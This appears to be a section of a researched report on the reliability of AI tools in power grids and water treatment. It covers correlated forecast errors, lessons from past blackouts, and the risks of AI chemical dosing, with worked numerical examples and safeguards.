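Neighbouring grid operators can share reserves because they are rarely all short of power at once. The operator in the earlier example, which uses an AI solar forecast, might have four neighbours with equally accurate forecasts. If the five forecasts have unrelated errors, an overestimate in one area often cancels an underestimate in another. The errors are more likely to coincide if all five operators use the same model.

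The size of the combined error depends on the correlation between the operators' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match:

Combined standard deviation = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of each operator's error, 200 MW, and n is the number of operators, five. Suppose the operators hold a total of 900 MW of reserve, which is about two standard deviations of their combined error if their individual errors are unrelated.

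| Correlation between errors | Combined standard deviation | Chance that 900 MW is too little | Reserve for the original level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 MW | 2% | 900 MW |
| 0.5 | 775 MW | 12% | 1,550 MW |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 18% | 2,000 MW |

If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, the operators run out of shared reserve about six times as often, even though no individual forecast has become less accurate. With a correlation of 1, they need 2,000 MW, the same total they would hold without sharing. An operator would not discover this by testing the forecast on its own area, because the danger appears only when someone compares errors across the whole group.

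In practice, solar forecast errors on different grids are never completely unrelated, since one bank of cloud can cover several grids. A shared model can also cause errors on several grids, through a gap in its training data or a faulty update that reaches every customer at once. Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. The AI weather models in the study of record-breaking weather came from different developers and still tended to miss the same records.

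Small utilities may be especially exposed. According to Stewart and colleagues, large utilities can build their own tools or test several, while small ones often buy a finished product and lack the bargaining power to get it changed. If a few suppliers dominate that market, many small utilities will have the same weaknesses.

Language models can share weaknesses too. All three agents in Trashchenkov's main test failed the same battery-scheduling task in the same way. In the short-circuit test by Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, all five models that completed the work underestimated the severity of one fault, with typical estimates of 0.034 to 0.045 against a true value of 0.053. The models came from three companies but had the same library of past cases, which may explain why they erred in the same direction. The errors were small and one fault is weak evidence, but a second AI system that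 uses the same data is not an independent check.

Models that agree with each other can also be right when the official answer is wrong. In another of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents identified the same faulty section of a network, and the benchmark marked them wrong because of a bug in its code. When models agree with each other but not with the reference, someone has to work through the physics to find out which answer is correct.

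Weather already causes errors to coincide in systems now in use, but it is still a projection that several grids could run short at the same time because their operators bought the same AI model.

### Finding out what the AI did

The lack of known AI-caused blackouts is reassuring only if utilities would recognise one. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Wilden also reports that outputs staff cannot audit are holding back wider use, which suggests that some utilities take the problem seriously.

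Poor records would hide near misses in particular. If an error in an AI forecast uses up most of the reserve but nobody loses power, there may be no investigation. Months later, the utility may no longer know which version of the model was running or which weather data it used. It could then blame the weather for an error that came from a software update, and make the same error again.

A detailed log can show why an AI agent failed. In their benchmark, Mylonas and colleagues logged every calculation that each agent requested. The log showed that Command-R had checked about 13% of the worst pairs of outages but reported almost none of them, because it usually didn't submit its list. Without the log, it would have looked as if the agent had failed to find them. An engineer would fix the submission problem by changing how the agent submits its results, whereas an agent that had searched in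 the wrong places would need a better search method.

EPRI has made decision auditing a design goal for Raphson, its experimental AI assistant for planning studies. Regulators could learn from New York's twice-yearly reports which AI tools each utility uses, but a six-month summary is too coarse to explain a single dispatch decision. To explain one, the utility would have to save the model version, the input data, the output and the operator's decision when the dispatch happens.

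## What do past blackouts show about poorly tested software?

The best-documented failures of grid software involve conventional programs, so they are only precedents for AI failures. Official investigators have examined four in detail: the North American blackout of 2003, a sudden loss of solar power in California in 2016, power cuts in Britain in 2019, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. They did not blame AI for any of these, and none is a clear case of urgent deployment. But in California nobody had run the test that would have exposed the fault, and in Britain a wind farm's owner had found a problem and not told the grid operator.

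### Would the records show an AI-caused outage?

AI could have caused an outage that these four investigations did not cover, and the usual records could easily miss it. Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news reports, so they include an outage only if someone has publicly linked it to AI. Grid authorities classify incidents by severity, not by the kind of software that was running. In Europe, expert panels investigate only the two most severe classes, according to the press briefing on the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. A near miss in which nobody lost power would probably never reach such a panel.

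Even a full investigation can fail to find some causes. After the 2025 blackout, some power plant owners told the expert panel they had no recordings of the fault, so the panel could not establish why their plants had disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes this admission and another, that the clocks at different sites did not match well enough to put every event in order.

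Companies and governments may also keep the causes of blackouts confidential. Spain's government left confidential material out of the 182-page version of its findings that it released, as the title of WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* indicates. Such a version could omit details of a company's control software.

### North America, August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

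On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that it affected 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

That afternoon, FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its control room alarms. MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, had no reliable state estimator. The times in this table come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*.

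| Time | Software | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives an unusable result | |
| 13:31 | | A 597 MW generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm | |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails | |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
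| 15:32 | | A second major line touches a tree |
| 15:41 | MISO's state estimator works again when run by hand | A third major line disconnects |
| 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators tell the IT staff about the alarms | |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is back in automatic operation | |
| 16:06 | | The cascade begins |

FirstEnergy's alarm program got stuck while processing an alarm, and new data piled up. When the main server failed, the system switched to the backup as designed, but it also transferred the stuck program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. After the restart, diagnostics showed every expected program running. The IT staff concluded that the problem was over and did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through.

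The alarm system did not alert the operators when it failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the information. The operators had been without alarms for 88 minutes when they told the IT staff about the problem. The remaining fix was a complete restart, but they decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would temporarily have left them with even fewer tools.

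MISO's trouble began when its model showed a line as in service that was actually out. An analyst corrected the model but had turned off the trigger that ran the state estimator every five minutes, and went to lunch after forgetting to turn it back on. When staff noticed the trigger was off at about 14:40, the model was wrong about a second line, and they needed another hour to get a good result.

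At the time of the 2003 blackout, MISO considered its state estimator "still under development and not fully mature". This is the blackout's closest parallel to urgent deployment, but the official account of that afternoon does not suggest that a crisis had rushed the tool into use. FirstEnergy, by contrast, had an old system that it had used since 1995, last updated substantially in 1998, and already decided to replace.

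More ordinary testing might not have found the alarm bug. An employee of GE Energy, which made the software, told The Register (2004) that customers had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. The bug was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to find it in roughly a million lines of code, and could reproduce it only by slowing the program down, according to a copy of the article on the Interesting People mailing list.

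If the bug appears once in three million hours, a utility that ran the software in shadow mode for six months would have about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing it. But if a hundred utilities ran the software around the clock, one of them would encounter the bug about every three and a half years. The bug may also be more likely to appear in an emergency, when many alarms arrive at once, so millions of ordinary hours are weak evidence of how the software will behave in one.

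A simple independent check would have caught the alarm failure even if nobody had found the bug. A second program could have sent a test alarm every few minutes and alerted the operators if it did not come through. A utility could test an AI assistant that summarises alarms in the same way, by regularly feeding it a known fault and checking that the fault appears in the summary. Checking only that the assistant is running would repeat the mistake FirstEnergy's IT staff made, and a second copy of the same model could fail the way FirstEnergy's backup server did.

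The software's share of the blame for the blackout is disputed. GE Energy (2004) objected strongly to claims that its program caused it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames decisions by people and organisations, and argues against explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The three lines carried 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated power when they failed, so none was overloaded. FirstEnergy had let the trees under them grow too tall. It also did not routinely study whether its grid could survive the next failure.

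Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, thought that FirstEnergy could have kept the blackout local by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. This supports NERC's view that the blackout was preventable. The alarms mattered because operators who do not know that their lines are failing have no reason to disconnect customers.

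### California, August 2016: solar farms that misread a fault

At 11:45 a.m. on August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line in Southern California. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Solar farms over a wide area still cut their output by a total of 1,178 MW, although none lost its connection to the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss to the way the farms' inverters responded to the fault.

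About 700 MW disconnected because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had dropped to 57 hertz or less, when it never went below 59.867. A short circuit makes the normally smooth voltage wave jump and distort. At 60 hertz, each wave lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and if a jump delays the end of one wave by just 0.9 milliseconds, that wave on its own looks like 57 hertz. The inverters were set to disconnect after only 10 milliseconds, which is less than one full wave, so they reacted to the distortion before it had passed.

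Inverters supplying roughly another 450 MW paused because the voltage was too low. Most inverters in use at the time stopped feeding in power whenever the voltage was more than 10% above or below normal. The paused inverters came back over about two minutes, while the disconnected ones had to wait at least five.

The 57-hertz setting came partly from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard that had taken effect eleven weeks earlier. The standard listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. NERC meant that generators were allowed to disconnect, but many manufacturers thought disconnection was required. The standard also used language suited to conventional power stations, not inverters.

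Solar power had grown quickly. Large solar farms in CAISO's area had reached a peak of 9,800 MW, and on days of low demand they supplied up to 47% of the electricity. NERC's investigators did not report that anyone had waived a test to speed up this growth. After the event, manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model gave a frequency reading far below the true one. This test had not been part of the process, although manufacturers could have run it with recordings of earlier faults before selling thousands of the devices.

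An operator could test an AI tool the same way by replaying recordings of past disturbances, including the distorted and missing measurements, before the tool has any influence on the grid. Clean simulated data would leave out the kind of measurements that misled the inverters.

Once engineers knew what to look for, they found the problem was common. They counted eleven losses by May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. They may have missed others, because the monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds and an inverter can pause and recover in less time. Brief bad instructions from an AI tool could go unnoticed for the same reason.

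The false frequency readings were fairly easy to deal with. The manufacturer and CAISO agreed to make the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The pauses at low voltage were harder to fix in inverters already installed. At least one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others had dismantled the laboratories they would need to test a fix.

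NERC followed its report with an alert to the owners of solar plants, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*. The federal energy regulator, FERC, had recently required new renewable plants to help control voltage and stay connected through disturbances, as National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* describes. These measures did not end the problem:

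- In October 2017, another wildfire in Southern California led to the loss described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).
- California had two more such losses in spring 2018, the subject of NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report*.
- In May 2021, Texas lost more than 1,100 MW of solar output, some of it up to 200 miles from the original fault, according to NERC (2021).
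- In April 2023, it happened in Utah. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* again urges the industry to act.
- In 2024, there were four more in the western United States, the largest of 1,046 MW, according to WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*.

The flaw in the inverters may have differed between events, but each time the grid's protection cleared an electrical fault normally and the grid still lost generation. In October 2023, seven years after the Blue Cut fire, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for inverters.

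This event resembles a rapid spread of AI more closely than the other three do. A climate technology spread faster than people learned how it behaved under stress, and many copies of the same software failed in the same way at the same moment, as copies of a shared AI model could. But a supplier can update a model on a central server much more easily than it can update thousands of devices in the desert.

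### Britain, August 2019: a known problem, four days before the fix

On August 9, 2019, lightning caused a routine fault on Britain's transmission grid, and some small generators disconnected. Almost at once, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm and the Little Barford power station had separate technical problems and stopped supplying power. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, the combined loss was greater than the reserve, so frequency fell, which made more small generators disconnect. Automatic equipment then cut off more than 1 million customers.

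Power was back within 45 minutes, but rail delays continued into Sunday, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a review for the British government. The rail regulator found that software flaws on some trains had caused long delays, according to Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*.

The Hornsea One wind farm at first responded correctly to the fault. Within a few hundred milliseconds, its control system began reacting in a way that its operator, Ørsted, had not expected, and automatic protection disconnected most of the turbines, cutting output from 799 MW to 62 MW. Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019) quotes Ørsted's explanation that the cause was an electrical resonance, a back-and-forth swing that the control system did not damp enough.

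Current±'s *Blackout investigation* describes two earlier signs of trouble. About ten minutes before the lightning strike, the same instability had appeared without reducing output. Ørsted's modelling had also shown problems with the voltage control system at the wind farm's full capacity of 1,200 MW. Ørsted had not shared these results with the grid operator, and had scheduled a software update to fix the problem for August 13, four days after the power cut.

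In this case, testing had found the defect, but the wind farm kept running while it waited for the fix. There is no evidence that a crisis was the reason. Ørsted may have thought the defect was a risk only at full output, but the wind farm failed at two-thirds of full output. If the grid operator had known about the defect, it could have asked for lower output or held more reserve for those four days.

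The owners of Hornsea One and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million. Ofgem found that the grid operator had not broken its rules in any way that contributed to the power cut, but it recommended more robust testing of generators and better modelling of complex ones. The wind farm's software was only part of the cause. Little Barford failed separately and the small generators made things worse, so Hornsea One's failure alone might not have led to a power cut.

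The most useful lesson for AI is that a utility buying a forecasting model or an AI controller depends on the supplier to report known defects, including ones that seem to matter only under unusual conditions. A contract could require the supplier to report a defect within a day and let the utility return to its older method until the supplier fixes the defect.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: voltage out of control

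At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and some areas of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours. The expert panel that investigated found several interacting causes. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), they included gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected or cut their output quickly.

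Voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If a plant that produced 100 MW and absorbed 20 units of reactive power cut its output to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 units, and the voltage would rise even if it was already too high.

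Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's final report:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid went through two periods of *oscillation*, in which power and voltage swing back and forth. Grid operators calmed the swings, but their measures raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power. Voltage began to climb.
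3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
4. By 12:33:18, another 1,655 MW had disconnected, and each loss pushed the voltage higher.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later, the last link to France was gone.

The emergency systems worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. The systems disconnected customers, which does not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

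Spain's grid also had very little safety margin. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but required some generators to stay connected only up to 435. Others disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had chosen settings that broke the rules. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

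Operators could lower the voltage with equipment called shunt reactors, but they had to connect it by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were providing.

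Software settings mattered a great deal, but the main problem was outdated rules. Spanish renewable plants had long been required to be able to control voltage, but the grid operator was not using this ability. It planned to start in the last quarter of 2025, months after the blackout, according to a presentation by EPRI (2025). A useful technology that was already available was therefore deployed too late, rather than rushed into service.

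*Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) puts more weight on the oscillations than the panel did, which treated them as a precondition and not as the direct cause. It describes a feedback loop between the control systems of many devices, none of which had to malfunction. On either account, testing each device separately would not have been enough. AI controllers installed on one grid by different companies could likewise each pass their own tests and still push the voltage in the wrong direction together.

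### Did AI fail in the Iberian blackout?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a very different account. It says the blackout happened in "a highly digitalized grid with extensive AI integration", and claims that AI systems meant for forecasting and stability gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when they were most needed.

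The record does not support this claim. Xiao and colleagues do not name any AI system, say who operated it, or describe what it did that day. For the blackout, they cite a public health article, an engineering society's journal and a market research note, but not the expert panel, which had published its final report six months earlier. They twice cite a 2022 article for statements about the 2025 blackout.

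They also describe the trigger as the loss of about 15,000 MW in five seconds, but the panel found that the cascade started with a loss of just over 2,500 MW in 78 seconds. The larger figure may describe the collapse that followed, when a warning would have come too late to help.

ENTSO-E's summary and briefing do not mention AI. Spanish or Portuguese companies may well have used it to forecast solar output, but there is no evidence that any such tool failed or that a better one would have prevented the blackout. Xiao and colleagues' general argument that AI for power grids needs testing under rare and extreme conditions is stronger, and it does not depend on the Iberian example.

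heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* interprets the final report as showing that the grid had, if anything, too little automation where it mattered. The panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. This does not require AI, because a conventional controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a set level. Engineers can test that controller beforehand against voltage recordings from April 28.

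## What can go wrong when AI runs water treatment and supply?

AI is closer to direct control in water treatment than in grid balancing. K-water, South Korea's national water company, runs plants where software sets the chemical doses itself, and it now sells the system abroad. No one has documented a case of AI in a water system injuring anyone. But most published results come from the owners and sellers of these systems, and a bad dose could make people ill without anyone tracing the illness to it.

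### Why dosing is hard

A treatment plant has to make drinking water of steady quality from a river whose water keeps changing. Storms wash in mud and organic matter, droughts can bring algae, and rain after a wildfire carries in ash. Each of these changes how much coagulant and chlorine the water needs, sometimes within an hour.

Adding too little or too much of a treatment chemical does harm. With too little coagulant, fine particles get past the settling tanks and clog the filters, and they can shield germs from the chlorine. Too much coagulant can make the particles repel each other again, so they stop clumping. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, while too much forms more by-products, some of which may raise the risk of cancer over many years.

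Water can also take hours to pass through mixing, settling and filtering, so operators find out late if a dose has left it cloudy. A controller that corrects the dose only after the result is measured (*feedback control*) will react too slowly to a storm. *Feedforward control* sets the dose from measurements of the incoming water. AI is most useful for feedforward control, because the link between river water and the right dose is complicated and a plant's records contain many examples of it.

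Operators commonly add more coagulant than the water needs, to protect against surprises. An AI system can save chemicals by judging more accurately how much the water needs or by reducing that margin, much as a grid operator with a better forecast might cut its reserve. Operators can't tell from the chemical bill alone how the system made the savings.

### A sensor that drifts

Suppose a plant adds 2.5 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water. Impurities use up 1.5, and 1.0 remains when the water leaves a tank 30 minutes later. Engineers judge disinfection by multiplying the remaining chlorine by the contact time. This plant needs a result of at least 15 and normally gets 30.

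A learned controller adjusts the dose to keep the outlet sensor's reading at 1.0. The sensor then starts to drift, reading 0.05 too high after one day, 0.10 after two, and so on, so the controller keeps lowering the dose.

| Day | Sensor reading | True chlorine | Dose | Disinfection (minimum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 15 |
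| 14 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 9 |

On day 14 the control room screen looks normal and the plant is using 28% less chlorine, which a manager could mistake for a success of the AI. That night a storm raises the amount of chlorine that impurities use up from 1.5 to 1.8, so none is left when the water leaves the tank. The sensor reads 0.7 too high, so its reading drops only to 0.7. The controller raises the dose, but the better-treated water takes half an hour to come through, and in that time a plant that treats 260,000 cubic metres a day would send out about 5,400 cubic metres with no chlorine left. The controller then brings the reading back to 1.0, when the true level is only 0.3.

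A conventional feedback controller would make the same mistake, but a learned one may keep underdosing after a technician has fixed the sensor if the utility retrains it on recent data. Those records pair low doses with normal readings, so the model learns that low doses are correct.

If staff tested the water by hand every day and recalibrated the sensor whenever the two readings differed by more than 0.2, they would catch the drift on day 5, while the water is still safe. A second sensor would also work if technicians calibrate it separately.

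A hard limit on the chlorine dose also helps, but it has to include a minimum as well as a maximum. A minimum of 2.2 would take effect on day 6 and hold the true chlorine level at 0.7 in ordinary water. In the storm, it would leave a level of 0.4 and a disinfection result of 12, which is still too low. A minimum of 2.3 would be just enough. The utility therefore has to set the minimum for the worst water it expects, which reduces how much chlorine the AI can save.

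The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology has demonstrated a more elaborate safeguard. According to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and the system tests each predicted dose in a *digital twin*, a simulation of the plant, before using it. If the twin can block a dose, it acts as a *runtime check*, a separate test that stops any action that would break a safety limit. It could catch a dose that doesn't suit the measured water, but if its data comes from the drifting sensor, the wrong dose will pass.

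### K-water's AI plants

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a company presentation, describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone treatment. The models update every one to five minutes. To set the coagulant dose, the software uses the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity to sort it into one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae. A model for that type then predicts the dose, and the system applies it.

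K-water's main safety argument is speed. Shin reports that operators who rely on laboratory tests take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

The models learn from one to three years of data, though, so a plant with five bad storms a year would give them 5 to 15 examples. If water is unlike any of the ten types, such as water full of wildfire ash, the software will still assign it to one of them unless the designers have included a way to reject it. Shin also gives inflows of pollutants as a reason to adopt AI, but many pollutants would barely change the four measurements the software uses to sort water.

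The reported savings are hard to assess. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that K-water's first AI plant cut chemical use by 14% and power use by 10%, but does not say who measured this. Shin reports a 4% chemical saving in the first trial at Hwaseong. The later system may be better, but the river may also have been cleaner, and neither source compares the incoming water before and after.

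Shin puts the yearly savings across K-water's 43 plants at about $6.8 million. Blue Dot Network projects almost the same amount, 9.5 billion won. Nearly half of Shin's figure, $3.15 million, comes from replacing staff inspections of equipment with automatic monitoring. Those inspections can also catch faults that the sensors miss, so part of the saving may come from removing a safeguard.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded that human involvement in the doses at Hwaseong is "minimal", but that 25 employees work there in teams of four, so someone is available to take over. A person who can test the water by hand is especially valuable in a crisis, when the models have the fewest examples to draw on. It is therefore strange that Blue Dot Network praises the system because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises".

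K-water's rollout does not look urgent. The company spent two years on development, began a pilot in 2021, and expanded to other plants between 2022 and 2024. However, Shin dates "performance verification" to 2024, when the expansion was nearly over, and an international standard for evaluating such plants is still not final. Busan Metropolitan City is moving more slowly. It started consulting on an AI treatment plant in March 2026 and plans to finish it in 2029.

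Exports may be riskier because the rivers are different. In October 2026, K-water agreed to bring its coagulant and chlorine control to a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day. Its first such export, to Ho Chi Minh City, came six months earlier. The ZDNet Korea report by 주 (2026), *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출*, describes three phases that gradually extend the AI's role. K-water could use these phases to collect local data, including from a rainy season.

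### Pumps, leaks and sewers

K-water also uses AI to forecast water demand and choose the combination of pumps that delivers the lowest pressure the network needs. This saves electricity but leaves less spare pressure for when firefighters open a hydrant or a main bursts. If the pressure drops far enough, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks in the pipes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* that machine learning can perform badly in the worst case, and they restrict their learned pump controller to a set of safe actions. They tested it on a building's water supply, which is a much easier case than a city's.

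Leak detection is one of the safest uses of AI in this sector. Crews use the software to decide where to dig, and if it is wrong, the utility has wasted a day's work or has a leak it would have had anyway. The environmental magazine article *2026대한민국ESG친환경대전, 환경 분야 AI 서비스 7종 공개* (김, 2026) describes a South Korean state programme for the fast commercialisation of AI products, which covers services from leak detection to flood prediction. A fast timetable makes sense for leak detection but is much riskier for flood prediction.

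Many older cities have sewers that carry both rain and sewage and overflow into rivers in heavy rain. Sensors and movable gates let a utility hold some of the water in parts of the network that still have room. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that automatic controls in Cincinnati cut overflows by 247 million gallons a year, but it describes conventional control software, not AI. In Evansville, Indiana, software sold by Xylem advises the operators, and the company's own *Evansville water and sewer utility* reports 100 million gallons less overflow. Overflows also depend heavily on rainfall, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead unless it accounts for the weather.

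Regulators can also create time pressure. *Rapid Design and Deployment of Real Time Control for CSO Compliance* describes how a city-wide system in Newcastle, England, was installed quickly as the rules on sewer overflows tightened. A deadline like this could lead a utility to cut tests, though there is no sign that Newcastle's did.

The most useful independent figures come from sewage treatment. South Korea's government spent more than 60 billion won on smart sewage plants that were supposed to save electricity and chemicals. The pilots had no performance criteria, and 5 of the 17 plants used more electricity or chemicals during the project, according to a Segye Ilbo newspaper report by 김 (2026), *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다*. The figures come from ministry data disclosed after a request from a member of parliament's office.

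The member, Lee Yong-woo, belongs to the governing Democratic Party, so party rivalry probably doesn't explain the criticism. Some "smart" plants may not use AI, and some may have treated more sewage than before. Without criteria set in advance, the ministry has no good way to tell whether a system failed or conditions were harder that year.

Individual results can still look good. Guri City reported 14% less chemical use and 28% less air from its blowers during a trial of its own system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings*. Guri's figures alone would give too favorable a picture of sewage plants in general.

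*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the model controls nothing and the operator decides what to do. The model takes about 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor to simulate how a sewage plant will respond to a planned change, so an operator can try several options before a shift.

### Switching the AI off

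If a leak detector or an advisory model stops working, the utility mostly loses time and money. Sewer gates need a safe default position, because a gate stuck shut in a storm could flood streets. If AI dosing fails at a drinking water plant, staff have to go back to laboratory tests and reference tables, and to the slower response that K-water wanted to avoid.

Running a water plant by hand takes people. When ransomware disabled the control computer at a wastewater plant in Maine in 2021, staff ran the plant manually and made more frequent rounds until they had restored the computer, according to CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems*. A utility that had used AI to cut its staff might not have enough people for those rounds. Shin lists regional depopulation among K-water's reasons for adopting AI, so the places that most want automation may also have the most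 trouble running their plants without it.

### Oldsmar, 2021

The best-known case of a dangerous dose setting did not involve AI. It happened at a small treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000 people. On February 5, 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said at the time that acidity alarms would have alerted staff if the operator had missed it.

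Three days later the county sheriff announced that a hacker had done it. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021), a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, also blamed "unidentified cyber actors". Officials later cited Oldsmar in support of new cybersecurity spending and rules.

Two years later Braithwaite gave a very different account, calling the incident a "non-event" that staff had resolved in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported him saying that the FBI's four-month investigation had pointed to employee error. By his account, the employee who caught the change had probably made it. *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported that the FBI told CyberScoop only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, which does not rule one out.

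An information-sharing group for water utilities had suggested early on that someone may have meant to change 100 to 111 and typed the new number without deleting the last two zeros, which gives 11,100.

The official record is still confusing. CISA added the FBI's statement to a later version of its advisory, but that version still begins by saying that intruders got in. The advisory's revision list includes only a change to the PDF in February 2021.

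On either account, a person watching the screen fixed the setting before the software raised an alarm, so the case supports keeping an attentive operator. It gives less reassurance that an operator would catch an AI dosing error, because a jump to 111 times the normal value is easy to spot. In the drifting-sensor example, the dose fell by 2% of its starting value each day while the screen kept showing a normal reading.

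After Oldsmar, CISA recommended physical limits, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. The advice applies to AI as well, because the pump limits the dose whether a bad command comes from a hacker, a typing error or a model. The pump cannot prevent an underdose, so protecting against that requires a minimum flow or an independent alarm.

### Can small utilities test AI?

Small utilities would probably find it harder to test an AI system, but there is little evidence that they are more likely than large ones to adopt one. The known buyers of AI dosing are mostly large utilities. Shin puts K-water's expansion at $31.9 million, or roughly $750,000 a plant, which is a lot for a town with a few thousand customers. Regulation can also slow adoption. After visiting K-water, an American Water Works Association delegate said that US regulation "does not allow for the quick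 adoption of innovation" (AWWA, 2024).

AI may become cheaper, and larger organisations are encouraging smaller ones to use it. K-water has drawn up a plan for AI in local water supply. The World Bank helped bring water providers from countries including Kenya, Cambodia and the Solomon Islands to see K-water's AI plants. A small utility could also get AI without seeking it out, as a new feature in control software it already uses.

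The utility would have few resources for checking that feature. PBS NewsHour's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* (2021) describes treatment plants as typically short of money and less well protected against hackers than the power grid. According to ProPublica, a 2018 US law required only water systems with more than 3,300 customers to assess their own physical and electronic risks. Neither fact is about AI, but a utility that struggles to secure its computers is unlikely to have someone who can evaluate a dosing model.

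A small utility also learns less from a trial. If storms disrupt a river's water quality five times a year on average, a three-month trial at one plant has about a 29% chance of including no disruptions. K-water could run the same trial at 43 plants and expect more than 50, though some would come from the same storm. A small utility can learn from more storms by sharing results with others on similar rivers. It can also afford the simplest protections, a daily hand test and a pump of the right size, and neither requires understanding the model.

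### What the lack of injuries means

The lack of recorded incidents is some evidence that AI dosing does not often cause disasters, since an outbreak that put hundreds of people in hospital would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against rare or mild harm. If all 43 K-water plants had used AI dosing for two full years without an incident, that would be 86 plant-years. Even with perfect records, if each plant averaged one incident every 29 years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

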